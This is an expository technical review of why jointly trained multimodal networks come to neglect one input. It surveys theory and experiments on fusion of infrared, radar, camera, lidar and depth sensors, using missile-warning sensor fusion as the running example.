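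How much joint training neglects radar depends on how much of the error infrared removes. With cross-entropy, the error never reaches exactly zero, so the radar encoder continues to learn a little. If infrared gets some training examples wrong, the error on those stays large and the radar encoder can learn from them. Overfitting may therefore worsen the neglect, because an infrared encoder that memorizes its difficult examples removes the error on the cases where radar could have helped most. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tested this link.

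### How a small lead grows

If the two features in the example had been identical, each would have supplied half of the logit. But when Wu and colleagues fed networks the same image twice, individual networks still favoured one copy, and which one varied from run to run. The shared error can explain this only if there is some initial difference for it to preserve. *Modality Competition* traces that difference to the encoders' random starting weights and proves, for a simplified network, that a small initial lead can decide which modality the network learns.

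The proof assumes that each example belongs to one of K classes and has two inputs, which it models as

X¹ = M¹z¹ + ξ¹ and X² = M²z² + ξ²

The superscripts 1 and 2 mark the modality. Each column of the matrix M is a pattern that belongs to one class, and the numbers in z, most of which are zero, set how strongly each pattern appears. The last term, ξ, is noise. In most examples, the pattern of the correct class stands out clearly. In a small fraction, μ₁ for the first modality and μ₂ for the second, that pattern is so faint that patterns from other classes hide it. The paper calls such data insufficient. A radar return in which clutter hides the warhead would be a rough equivalent.

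The network uses late fusion. For each class it has m neurons per modality, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of its input and passes it through an activation function σ. The score for class j adds up the results:

fⱼ(X) = Σ σ(⟨w, X¹⟩) + Σ σ(⟨v, X²⟩)

Here w and v are the weights of the neurons for class j in the two modalities, and the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum. The model predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts these weights by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss.

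The function σ is zero for negative sums, x^q / (qβ^(q−1)) for sums x between 0 and a threshold β, and linear above β. The exponent q is an integer of at least 3. A neuron's gradient contains the slope of σ, which is proportional to x^(q−1) between 0 and β. A neuron that responds weakly to a pattern therefore also learns that pattern slowly.

Let Γ (gamma) measure how well the best-matching neuron in one modality fits the pattern of a class. Early in training, each step changes it by roughly

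Γ(next) = Γ + ηAΓ^(q−1)

where η is the learning rate and A is roughly constant. With q = 4, Γ grows in proportion to its own cube. Suppose two modalities have equally strong patterns but start at 0.10 and 0.09 by chance. The table follows them until the leader reaches 1.0, treating the steps as very small.

| Share of the time elapsed | Leading modality | Trailing modality |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
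| 76% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 97% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

For most of this time the two modalities are fairly close. The leader then accelerates sharply, going from about 11% ahead to almost five times the trailing modality's value. If growth were proportional to Γ, the ratio between them would stay constant, and the trailing modality would be at 0.90 when the leader reached 1.0.

This phase, the first of two in the proof, ends when the leading modality's neurons reach the straight part of σ. In the second phase, the network's scores for the correct class rise, the loss begins to fall, and the shared error shrinks, as in the example with two fusion weights. The trailing modality's neurons are still on the flat part of σ, so their gradient contains two small factors, the shared error and the slope of σ. In the proof, these neurons stay close to their starting values until the training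 loss has nearly converged.

The strength of each modality's pattern in the training data also influences which modality wins. The proof multiplies each initial Γ by a factor for this strength, then compares the results. With q = 4 and a constant pattern strength, the factor is proportional to the strength squared. A modality that starts at 0.09 but has a pattern 20% stronger would count as 0.09 × 1.44, or about 0.13, and overtake one that starts at 0.10. Even a modality with a much weaker pattern has some chance of winning, because its best neuron may happen to start with an unusually good match.

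This fits Wu and colleagues' results quite well, because their networks favoured one input more often than the other only when the two inputs differed.

### What the theorem guarantees

According to Theorem 5.1 in *Modality Competition*, a network trained on one modality makes no errors on the training data after enough steps. Its error on new data is about μ, the fraction of examples in which that modality is insufficient, because the network has learned the patterns and fails only where they are too faint.

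Theorem 5.2 concerns joint training. The joint network also reaches zero training error, so the training results would give an engineer no hint of a problem. The theorem then considers each encoder separately, connected to the same fixed output layer. With probability p₂, the encoder for modality 1 has a test error of at least 1/K, and with probability p₁ the encoder for modality 2 does. In symbols:

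error of encoder 1 ≥ 1/K with probability p₂, and error of encoder 2 ≥ 1/K with probability p₁, where p₁ + p₂ = 1 − o(1)

The o(1) term shrinks to zero as K grows, so with many classes one of the two encoders almost certainly fails in this sense. Each probability is at least m^(−O(1)), or one divided by some fixed power of m, the number of neurons per class and modality, so neither is negligible.

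The bound is modest. With 100 classes, it guarantees an error of at least 1%, about what an encoder would get if it missed one class entirely and identified all the others. The true error could be much higher, but the theorem does not prove that it is. Even so, 1/K can be far above the error of an encoder trained alone, because the proof assumes that μ is very small when K is large.

In the proof, each class has its own winning modality, so a network could learn some classes from infrared and others from radar. The overall accuracy of each encoder could then hide the network's dependence on one sensor for certain kinds of event.

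Corollary 5.3 gives the error of the whole joint network:

joint error ≈ p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂ ≥ min(μ₁, μ₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ act as the average chances, over the classes, that modality 1 or modality 2 wins. Suppose infrared is insufficient in 1% of cases and radar in 4%, and infrared wins 70% of the time. The joint error is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.9%, nearly twice that of infrared alone. A network that had learned both modalities properly could fail only when both were insufficient, which would be 0.04% of cases if their insufficiencies were independent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much accuracy a network can lose by learning only one input for each class.

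*Modality Competition* also reports an experiment on classifying items from pictures and text. The text-only network did better than the joint one. For some classes, including "fabric" and "business", a network trained only on pictures classified some items correctly, but the picture encoder from the joint network classified none correctly. The text encoder also lost accuracy on some classes. These results agree with the theory, but the encoders' loss of accuracy could have other causes.

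Several assumptions limit what the theorem can tell us about a real system:

- It holds when the number of classes is large. A warning model that distinguishes attacks from harmless events has two, so the theorem does not cover it directly.
- Each encoder has one layer, and fusion is a simple sum with fixed output weights. The paper maintains that the proof would adapt to output weights that learn.
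- The growth law comes from the curved part of σ. The activation function that engineers commonly use, ReLU, has a constant slope for positive sums and would not produce it in a one-layer encoder. In deeper encoders, the gradient of each layer contains the weights of the others, which may have a similar effect.
- The neurons start from small random weights. Encoders that engineers have already trained separately start with a good grasp of their patterns, and the theorem says nothing about them.

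Given the last assumption, pretraining might help, and *Modality Competition* cites the success of pretraining as consistent with its account. But it was not enough on Kinetics, where separate training followed by joint fine-tuning reached only 71.7%, still below images alone. A poor starting point therefore cannot fully explain that result, and overfitting remains a plausible part of the explanation.

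### Useful features and noise in the same neurons

The simplified network has no fusion layers where features from different modalities could interfere with each other. Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* that this interference causes a network to ignore an input. They use "collapse" to mean that a fusion model relies on only some of its modalities, which is a severe form of dominance.

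Fusion layers have a limited number of neurons, so a single neuron may be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features. For example, one neuron might respond to both the infrared feature of a rocket plume and radar clutter. Increasing that neuron's influence helps the model use the plume feature but also admits more clutter, while reducing it weakens both. As long as the plume feature is valuable, the clutter stays and cancels some of the benefit of radar's useful features. Using radar then hardly lowers the loss, so the model learns to do without it.

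Chaudhuri and colleagues give a lower limit for the share of neurons that mix modalities:

share ≥ m(m − 1) × d² / D²

In this formula, m is the number of modalities, d is the number of features from the smallest encoder, and D is the total number of features. For two encoders of equal size the limit is one half, and for three it is two thirds. The paper describes the increase as quadratic in the number of modalities, but for encoders of equal size the formula simplifies to (m − 1)/m, which levels off. The paper's theory predicts that as nearly all neurons become mixed, the gradient from useful features whose effect can be cancelled by noise falls toward zero.

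Training could avoid the conflict by giving each feature its own neuron. They argue that it tends not to, because gradient updates gradually become low-rank, meaning that they settle into a small number of independent directions. This leaves little room to store useful features and noise separately, so the network packs them together.

They tested this on MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records, with models that predict whether patients will die or return to hospital. As they increased the influence of the neglected input, the rank of the combined features fell, dropping abruptly at about four times the normal strength and ending below the rank of a network trained on that input alone. They interpret this to mean that the model, when forced to use the neglected input, had to draw on features it had already mixed with others.

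In another test, they replaced the neglected encoder with one trained to imitate features from the modality the model did use (knowledge distillation). The rank of its features stayed higher. For one existing model, the score for predicting deaths rose from 0.920 to 0.935, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A second method, which separates the noise explicitly, reached 0.938. Both scores improved as predicted, but the gains are small. Imitation also changes more about an encoder than the rank of its features, so the test does not show that the higher rank caused the improvement.

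Imitation also looks like a poor remedy for missile warning. It would make radar features more like infrared features, but officers value radar because its errors differ from infrared's. This is an inference from how the technique works, and nobody appears to have tried it on a missile-warning system.

Under the shared-error explanation, radar learns little because infrared has already removed most of the error. In the kind of collapse Chaudhuri and colleagues describe, a large error can remain, including mistakes that radar could have corrected, but the fusion layers cannot use radar's information without also letting in noise. This collapse does not depend specifically on the starting weights or on how fast each input overfits. Giving the radar encoder its own loss should help if the problem is too little gradient, but a better encoder may not be enough if the fusion layers mix its features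 with noise.

Parts of this theory rest on the assumption that every feature supplies the same amount of unique information about the answer. Radar and infrared features are unlikely to meet that assumption, because a bright plume and a faint echo can reveal very different amounts. Chaudhuri and colleagues leave the case of unequal features open. They also found that the harm to the neglected encoder grew as they added modalities, so this kind of interference may affect a two-sensor model less than it affected the hospital models.

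## Why redundant sensors make the neglect worse

Once infrared has removed most of the error, the radar encoder has little left to learn from. How long it then takes to learn depends on how much of radar's information infrared already provides. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (Zhang, Latham and Saxe, 2024) derives a formula for this delay in linear networks, which have no activation functions and so can only compute weighted sums of their inputs. They would make poor missile detectors, but they learn in bursts separated by long pauses, as many larger networks do, and their mathematics is simple enough to work through.

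### How the network learns one input first

The smallest late-fusion version has two weights in a row for each sensor:

output = (w₂ × w₁ × infrared) + (v₂ × v₁ × radar)

Training starts from small random weights and reduces the squared difference between the output and the target. Each step changes each radar weight, v₁ or v₂, in proportion to the other one times the covariance between the radar input and the remaining error (covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together). Both radar weights therefore barely change while they are tiny. The infrared pair follows the same rule.

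At first the output is close to zero, so the error is nearly equal to the target, and each input's pair of weights grows exponentially at a rate set by that input's covariance with the target. Suppose this covariance is 1 for infrared and 0.8 for radar, and all four weights start at 0.00001. When the infrared weights reach 1, the radar weights are only 0.1. An input's total weight is the product of its pair, so it is 1 for infrared and 0.01 for radar.

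The loss stops falling once the infrared weights have settled, which happens when the remaining error no longer covaries with the infrared input. The radar weights are still growing but are too small to affect the output, so the output is just a multiple of the infrared input. The network is close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall in some direction, in this case toward larger radar weights. This is the unimodal phase, which lasts until the radar weights have grown. It appears on a chart of the training loss as a flat stretch that an engineer could mistake for the end of training.

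### The ratio of learning times

Let t₁ be the time when the total weight of the first input reaches half of its plateau value, and t₂ the corresponding time for the second input. For late fusion, Zhang and colleagues obtain

t₂ / t₁ = 1 + (‖Σy₁‖ − ‖Σy₂‖) / ‖Σy₂ − Σy₁ Σ₁⁻¹ Σ₁₂‖

Here Σy₁ and Σy₂ hold the covariances of each input with the target, Σ₁ holds the covariances within the first input, and Σ₁₂ holds those between the two inputs. The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If each sensor supplies a single number with a variance of 1, this reduces to

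t₂ / t₁ = 1 + (a − b) / |b − ar|

where a and b are the covariances of infrared and radar with the target, and r is the correlation between the two sensors.

The numerator is infrared's initial advantage, and the denominator is the speed at which radar learns during the unimodal phase. By then the network outputs a × infrared, so its error is target − a × infrared, and the covariance of that error with radar is b − ar. As the sensors overlap more, r rises and radar can explain less of the remaining error.

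The table gives results for a = 1 and b = 0.8. The last column is radar's weight in the best linear prediction, (b − ar) / (1 − r²), which the network reaches if it trains long enough.

| Correlation between the sensors (r) | Radar's learning speed in the unimodal phase | t₂ / t₁ | Radar's final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.11 |
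| 0.8 | 0 | no finite time | 0 |

Radar's covariance with the target is 0.8 in every row, so radar alone would be equally useful in each. In the last row, however, it adds nothing to a linear prediction from infrared, and the network never learns to use it. Above r = 0.8 the delay shortens again, to a ratio of 3 at r = 0.9, but radar's final weight there is −0.53. The network would use radar to cancel part of the infrared signal, so a stronger radar return would lower the output.

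Zhang and colleagues checked the formula by training two-layer networks on artificial data, and the measured ratios followed it closely. Their target was the sum of the two inputs, so the second input always added something unless it was an exact multiple of the first. In that setting, a stronger correlation, positive or negative, always lengthened the unimodal phase. When the inputs were exact multiples of each other, the network learned only one of them.

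### A second sensor that repeats the first

To apply the formula to warning sensors, suppose that both measure the same fact, whether an attack is under way, and that their errors are independent. This is the ideal case for dual phenomenology. If a and b are now the sensors' correlations with the truth, the correlation between the sensors is a × b, and radar's learning speed in the unimodal phase becomes

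b − a × (ab) = b × (1 − a²)

The factor 1 − a² is the share of the variation in the truth that infrared fails to explain. Radar therefore learns at a speed proportional to what infrared gets wrong. With b fixed at 0.8, the formula gives:

| Infrared's correlation with the truth | t₂ / t₁ | Infrared's final weight | Radar's final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.7 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
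| 0.99 | 12.9 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The radar is the same in all three rows, but a better infrared sensor makes the network take longer to learn radar and gives radar a smaller final weight. Zhang and colleagues did not model missile warning, so this is an inference from their formula.

Let +1 stand for an attack and −1 for a harmless event, and suppose that infrared reads +1 and radar reads −1. With the weights in the last row, the output is about 0.91, only slightly below the 1.00 produced when both sensors read +1. With the weights in the first row, it would be about 0.36.

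The weights in the last row minimize the average squared error on data like the training data, where infrared was nearly always right, so they are not a mistake in training. But an officer values radar because its agreement with infrared largely rules out sunlit clouds and other errors that affect only infrared. Radar reduces the training loss only when it improves a prediction that infrared alone would have got wrong or left uncertain, not when it merely repeats the infrared report. If the training data contain few infrared errors, radar therefore gets little weight, and the model can do little to correct a new kind of infrared error.

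Engineers could add more examples of infrared errors to the training data, which would lower infrared's correlation with the truth. In the table, lowering that correlation from 0.99 to 0.90 raises radar's weight from 0.04 to 0.32. But infrared would then get less weight than its accuracy on ordinary cases justifies, so the model would do somewhat worse on those cases. Someone would have to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for protection against rare errors, because the training loss doesn't determine that tradeoff.

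### Misleading weights during training

While the network uses only infrared, the infrared weight also includes part of radar's contribution. In the first table's row for r = 0.5, the best final weights are 0.8 for infrared and 0.4 for radar, but the infrared weight on the plateau is 1. The extra 0.2 is radar's final weight multiplied by the correlation between the sensors. Zhang and colleagues call this mis-attribution. It disappears when the network learns radar, but anyone inspecting the model before then would overestimate how much the answer depends on infrared and underestimate what radar could contribute.

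With a negative correlation, the first weight is too low on the plateau instead of too high. With no correlation, the weight is correct from the start, and the late-fusion network behaves like two separately trained networks.

The network can also learn the less useful input first, which Zhang and colleagues call a superficial modality preference. In one of their examples, the inputs are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1, and the target is the first input plus four times the second. The first input's covariance with the target is 9 and the second's is 4, so the network learns the first input sooner. But the first input accounts for only 9 of the 25 units of variance in the target, while the second accounts for 16.

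The preference comes from the scale of the inputs. If engineers divide each input by its standard deviation, as they commonly do, the covariances become 3 and 4, and the network learns the second input first. This scaling always removes the mismatch for sensors that supply one number each. It may not do so for images or radar returns, which contain many correlated numbers, because some patterns across those numbers can still vary much more than others.

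### When data are scarce

With enough training data, the linear network eventually learns both inputs unless one is completely redundant, so the delay only adds computing time. To test the effect of too little data, Zhang and colleagues used inputs of 50 numbers each, added noise to the target, and trained on either 700 or 70 examples. With 700 examples, the early-fusion and late-fusion networks both had lower error on new data than a network trained on one input.

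With 70 examples, the late-fusion network learned the faster input and then began to overfit it, so the error on new data rose while the training loss stayed flat. Stopping when that error was lowest made the neglect permanent, because the network had barely begun to learn the second input. By the time the network had learned both, it had overfitted the first, and its error on new data could be worse than that of a network trained on one input. Wang and colleagues' image and sound networks had a similar problem, since no single stopping point suited both encoders.

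The two inputs in this experiment were uncorrelated. Redundant inputs would probably have made the neglect worse, because they would have lengthened the plateau and left the model more time to overfit the first input.

Small datasets can also contain correlations that arise by chance and are absent from the process that generated the data. Makino et al. (2023), in *Detecting Incidental Correlation in Multimodal Learning via Latent Variable Modeling*, call this incidental correlation. They argue that even when a network needs every input to predict the target correctly, spurious links between the inputs and the target can explain a small sample better than the true process does. A network that uses those links can then do without some of its inputs.

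With few training events, an infrared encoder could easily match the labels by chance. Suppose it can compute 1,000 independent yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with attacks. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the labels of ten training events, so the chance that at least one does is about 62%. With 30 events, that chance falls to about one in a million. Real encoders can compute far more features, and real attacks to train on are very rare.

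Makino et al. found that incidental correlation led models to neglect some inputs, in experiments on synthetic data and on two datasets that combine pictures with text. They propose detecting it by training a model that represents the spurious correlations as hidden variables, then measuring how far the distribution of those variables given the data differs from their prior distribution. A large difference suggests that engineers should collect more data. That is good advice for questions about photographs, but a missile-warning team cannot collect data from more real attacks at will. It could simulate attacks, although the simulator might introduce its own spurious patterns.

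### Early fusion as an escape

If late fusion causes the delay, an obvious response is to fuse the inputs earlier. In the smallest early-fusion network, both inputs share the second weight:

output = w₂ × (w₁ × infrared + v₁ × radar)

The correction to v₁ contains w₂ as a factor, so it grows when infrared makes w₂ grow. The saddle where the network has learned only infrared no longer exists, and the network learns both inputs at almost the same time.

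Intermediate fusion falls between the two. The weights in the layers after the fusion point grow while the network learns infrared, so part of radar's path is already trained when the network begins to learn radar. The more layers the inputs share, the shorter the unimodal phase. In late fusion, adding layers slows learning by the same factor for both inputs, so the ratio of their learning times does not change.

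Zhang and colleagues found the same trend in nonlinear networks that classified handwritten digits from two images. Noise corrupted the second image in 60% of the training examples and the first in 20%, and both were clean in the rest. The table shows how many times longer the network took to reach 50% accuracy from the image it learned later than from the one it learned earlier, averaged over five runs. The convolutional networks scan the images with small filters.

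| Layer where the inputs meet | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 6.38 | 2.53 |

Early fusion shortens the delay but doesn't change the solution that minimizes the loss, which is the same for early-fusion and late-fusion linear networks. If infrared's correlation with the truth is 0.99 and radar's is 0.8, radar's final weight is 0.04 in both. For a warning system with highly redundant sensors, this low weight seems to be a more serious problem than the delay, because longer training cannot fix it.

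Early fusion can also make a network neglect an input that is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a target equal to the first input plus a value that depended on whether two numbers in the second input had the same sign. A network can use the first input directly but must combine the two numbers before they become useful. Two-layer late-fusion networks learned both parts of the target every time. Early-fusion networks had difficulty learning the second part, and when the first input varied most widely, training could get stuck in a solution that used only that input. Early fusion could cause the same kind of failure in missile warning if the radar encoder has to find a complicated pattern while the infrared encoder only has to detect a bright plume.

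*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an even more extreme result. When every feature was enough on its own to give the right answer, the networks relied entirely on the simplest one, even though the features shared every layer. Randomizing that feature reduced their scores to about 0.5, which is chance, while randomizing all the others left the scores at a perfect 1.00. The pattern held for several kinds of network, on both synthetic data and images.

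Zhang and colleagues suggest that choosing a fusion point is a compromise between shared layers, which help the network learn its inputs together, and separate layers, which help it extract features particular to each input. Infrared images and radar returns differ so much that early fusion suits them poorly.

### From linear networks to ordinary ones

The formula assumes squared error, but a warning model would probably use cross-entropy. In linear networks, the ratio of learning times is the same for both losses because their early training steps differ only by a constant factor. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. The case where the network never learns the second input may not apply as exactly under cross-entropy, which never removes the error completely.

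Zhang and colleagues also tested two-layer networks with ReLU activations. The ratios again followed the formula closely, although training took about twice as long. But the target was still a weighted sum of the inputs. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) later proved in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* that two-layer ReLU networks learn exactly like linear ones, at half the speed, if the data are symmetric around zero and the neurons add no constant to their sums. The earlier test appears to meet those conditions, so it is weak evidence that the formula holds for tasks that need a nonlinear network.

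Plateaus like these can occur in several kinds of network. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves that, for fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, the best solution of a smaller network reappears in a larger one as a point where the gradient is zero. A large network can therefore pause at a solution that uses only a few of its neurons before it learns a more complex one.

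They analyse the path between these pauses only for two simple types of two-layer network. In the linear type, the data determine what the network learns first. In the other, which includes a simplified form of attention, differences in the random starting weights determine which neurons learn early and which learn late. This second type is closer to *Modality Competition*, where chance can determine which modality dominates. The pauses can disappear with larger starting weights.

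For a deep network that fuses radar and infrared, the ratio of learning times is therefore best used to predict only the direction of effects. The network should learn more slowly from the weaker sensor when the two sensors overlap more or when fusion happens later. The digit experiments support the effect of later fusion in nonlinear networks, but they did not vary how much the two images overlapped.

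The formula also assumes that both encoders start from small random weights. If engineers pretrain each encoder separately, the radar weights are no longer near zero when joint training begins. In a linear network this would shorten or remove the unimodal phase, but continued joint training would still lead to the same final weights. With infrared at 0.99 and radar at 0.8, joint training would reduce the weight of a well-trained radar branch from 0.8 to 0.04.

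## Dominance in models that fuse radar, infrared, cameras and lidar

Most measurements of dominance come from networks trained on sound, video and text. Networks that combine physical sensors show the same imbalance, but it is harder to interpret because one sensor is often much better than the other, and a good model should then rely on it more.

Most of the sensor studies use street scenes, in which a network has to draw a box around each car, pedestrian or other object. The studies measure performance by mean average precision (mAP), which rises when the network finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more accurately.

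### Two equally good inputs, used unequally

In *Modality Dominance-Aware Optimization for Embodied RGB–Infrared Perception*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied detectors whose networks fuse features from a visible-light and an infrared image of the same scene. On M3FD, a dataset with varied scenes and severe weather, a jointly trained detector did much better with visible images alone than with infrared images alone.

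Infrared alone worked about as well as visible light alone. Separately trained detectors of a standard design reached an mAP of 53.1% on infrared and 52.5% on visible light. On a more lenient score, which accepts any box that overlaps the true one by at least half, visible light was slightly ahead, at 80.9% against 79.5%. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the visible branch's gradients by three or five during training, the joint detector got worse. Its reliance on visible light therefore looks like dominance rather than a sensible preference for the better sensor. The cause may have been an under-trained infrared encoder or fusion layers that made poor use of a good one, and testing one input at a time cannot show which.

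To track the imbalance during training, they compute a Modality Dominance Index for each input:

index = δ × entropy + (1 − δ) × gradient size

A softmax function converts the input's feature map into shares that add up to 1, and the entropy measures how evenly activity spreads over the map. Four equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. For the second term, a small auxiliary detector predicts the objects from that input's features alone, and the gradient size measures how strongly the detector's error responds to changes in those features. Liu and colleagues normalize both terms, and δ sets the balance between them.

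Suppose the visible map has the four equal shares, the infrared map has the concentrated ones, the gradients are the same size, and δ is 0.5. If normalizing means dividing by the total for both inputs, visible light scores 0.70 and infrared 0.30, so visible light counts as dominant.

That conclusion may be wrong. An infrared image of a rocket plume could produce a feature map with one strong spot, which could be all the model needs. The map's low entropy would reduce infrared's index however much the model relied on it. The gradient term is also ambiguous, because it grows with the auxiliary detector's error, which is larger when the encoder is poorly trained. The index is at best an indirect measure of what the fused output depends on.

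Liu and colleagues rebalance the detector by multiplying each input's features by the other input's index. In the example, they would multiply the visible features by 0.30 and the infrared features by 0.70. They compared this method with two alternatives on LLVIP, a dataset of low-light images.

| Weights in the fusion step | mAP |
|---|---|
| More weight on the dominant input | 61.6% |
| Equal weights | 63.4% |
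| More weight on the weaker input | 64.5% |

With more weight on the dominant input, the fused detector did no better than one trained on infrared alone, which reached 61.7%. Putting more weight on the weaker input instead gained 1.1 points over equal weights. The full method reached 66.5%, but it also aligns the two sets of features and trains the weaker ones to imitate the stronger ones. Those two steps reached 65.2% without reweighting.

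The result is encouraging, but LLVIP differs from M3FD, the dataset on which the preference for visible light was demonstrated. Infrared is clearly the better input in low light (61.7% against 53.6% for visible light alone), so some imbalance would be reasonable.

### Justified reliance on lidar, with a small loss

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so it shows directly where an object is. A camera records colour and texture, but the network has to estimate distance from the image. Most detectors that combine the two rely mainly on lidar, according to *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (Cha, Joo and colleagues, 2024).

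They tested this on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes recorded with six cameras and a lidar. They took detectors trained with both types of sensor and removed one type. Both detectors in the table use intermediate fusion. CMT uses attention to gather features from the two types of sensor for each candidate object, and BEVFusion merges both sets of features on a shared overhead map.

| Detector and training | mAP with both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
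|---|---|---|---|
| CMT, trained on cameras | – | – | 40.6% |
| CMT, trained on lidar | – | 62.4% | – |
| CMT, trained on both | 70.3% | 61.7% | 38.3% |
| CMT, trained on both with added one-sensor losses | 71.3% | 63.6% | 42.5% |
| BEVFusion, trained on both | 68.5% | 60.4% | 0.2% |

The jointly trained CMT lost 46% of its score without lidar but only 12% without cameras. Much of this difference is justified, because lidar alone is far more informative than cameras alone (a score of 62.4% against 40.6%).

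The joint model also scored 2.3 points lower on cameras than the model trained only on cameras, and 0.7 points lower on lidar than the model trained only on lidar. These gaps are much smaller than the 23 points or more that Du and colleagues' motion encoders lost in joint training. They also include any loss from the later layers handling a missing input poorly, so the camera encoder itself may have lost less than 2.3 points.

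The fourth row is better evidence that ordinary joint training left camera information unused. Cha and colleagues trained the same design to find objects from both sensors, from lidar alone and from cameras alone, all at once and with a separate loss for each task. Its score with cameras alone rose to 42.5%, above the camera-only model's, and its score with both sensors rose by a point.

Adding cameras to lidar raised BEVFusion's score from 60.4% to 68.5%, so the camera features were useful when lidar was present, even though the model scored only 0.2% without it. Cha and colleagues conclude that BEVFusion fails to extract geometric information from the cameras. It might identify an object well from the images but be unable to locate it without lidar. A test that removes a whole sensor can therefore underestimate how much a model has learned from the remaining one.

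Sensors also degrade without failing completely. When Cha and colleagues cut the lidar from 32 beams to 4, CMT still reached 54.9% and BEVFusion 43.2%, while a lidar-only detector dropped to 31.8%. Both fused models used the cameras when the lidar data was sparse.

### Different objects, distances and directions

Cha and colleagues' added losses raised CMT's mAP by similar amounts at all distances: 1.3 points within 20 metres, 1.0 between 20 and 30 metres, and 1.1 beyond 30 metres. They had expected neglect of the cameras to hurt most at long range, because few laser pulses return from a distant object.

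In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) examined how the value of each sensor varies. They ran separately trained camera and lidar detectors on the same scenes and recorded which objects each one found. The table gives their results for 187,544 objects in nuScenes. The last column is the share of objects that only the camera found minus the share that only lidar found, so a negative number favours lidar.

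| Objects | Both found it | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Camera minus lidar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | −13.8 |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% | −21.3 |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% | −14.3 |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% | −7.1 |
| Bicycles | 21.3% | 14.2% | 18.5% | 46.0% | −4.3 |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% | +2.5 |
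| Within 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | −3.1 |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | −11.5 |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | −19.2 |
| Beyond 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | −15.0 |

The average difference of −13.8 points favors lidar. That holds for trucks but not for small objects such as traffic cones, which return few laser pulses but can still be clear in an image. The difference also varied with direction. It was −7 points in front of the car and −20 behind it, probably because the rear camera has a wider-angle lens.

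Cao and colleagues call this difference modality dominance. Because it compares two separate detectors, it measures which sensor is more informative about an object, not which one a fused model relies on. A difference near zero can mean either that both detectors usually succeed or that both usually fail.

They did, however, use the results to test fused models. They built a map of how reliable each sensor is at each position, based on distance, direction and the density of lidar points, and added it to the fusion step of four pretrained detectors. BEVFusion's mAP rose from 68.5% to 69.6%. The same extra training without the map gave 68.8%, and a map of random values gave 68.3%, so most of the gain came from the information in the map. The other three detectors gained 1.3, 0.4 and 0.1 points, and the last gain was not statistically significant. This suggests that some fused detectors had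 not fully learned how reliable each sensor is at each position. Those that already adjusted their fusion to the scene gained less.

The percentages depend on the pair of detectors. With an older and weaker camera detector, the camera-only share for pedestrians fell from 13.7% to 6.4%, but was still higher than the share for cars. A more serious limitation for missile warning is that Cao and colleagues counted only whether a detector found real objects. Two-sensor confirmation exists largely to catch false alarms, and the sensor that misses fewer objects may still raise more of them.

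Their analysis also leaves out lighting and weather, because no dataset records them for each object. Cha and colleagues' tests give a rough idea of the effect. A camera-only detector scored 41.9% in rain and 17.2% at night, while a lidar-only detector scored 64.0% in rain and 37.5% at night. Lidar needs no daylight, so the night scenes must have been harder for reasons besides darkness, but the camera detector lost a larger share of its score.

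### A bad start that longer training did not repair

Zhang and colleagues' linear networks eventually learn to use the second input if they are trained for long enough, unless that input is completely redundant. An experiment with colour and depth images suggests that longer training may not always be enough in real networks.

*Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (Long, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines three existing detectors that use colour and depth to find defects in manufactured products. It measures the average squared gradient of the loss for each encoder's weights (the trace of the Fisher information matrix) as an indicator of how much information the encoder is acquiring. When the detectors were trained on one input at a time, the values for colour and depth were similar and changed in similar ways. In joint training, the value for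 one input became much higher than the other in the early stages. This implies that joint training, rather than the inputs themselves, caused the difference.

The shared error would produce this pattern. But gradient size does not directly measure what an encoder has learned, and a small gradient can also mean the encoder has little left to learn.

Long and colleagues then blurred one or both inputs for part of training before returning to the original images. The table gives the results for two of the detectors on photographs and depth scans of real products. The score is the percent chance that the detector ranks a defective item above a sound one.

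| Training | CFM | EasyNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.4 | 92.6 |
| Colour blurred at the start | 88.2 | 82.5 |
| Depth blurred at the start | 86.8 | 85.4 |
| Both blurred at the start | 78.4 | 74.8 |
| Both blurred at the start, then 200 extra passes through the data | 79.3 | 75.0 |
| Both blurred later in training | 94.1 | 91.8 |

Training CFM for 200 more passes, four times its usual 50, recovered only 0.9 of the 17 points lost. The same blurring later in training did little harm.
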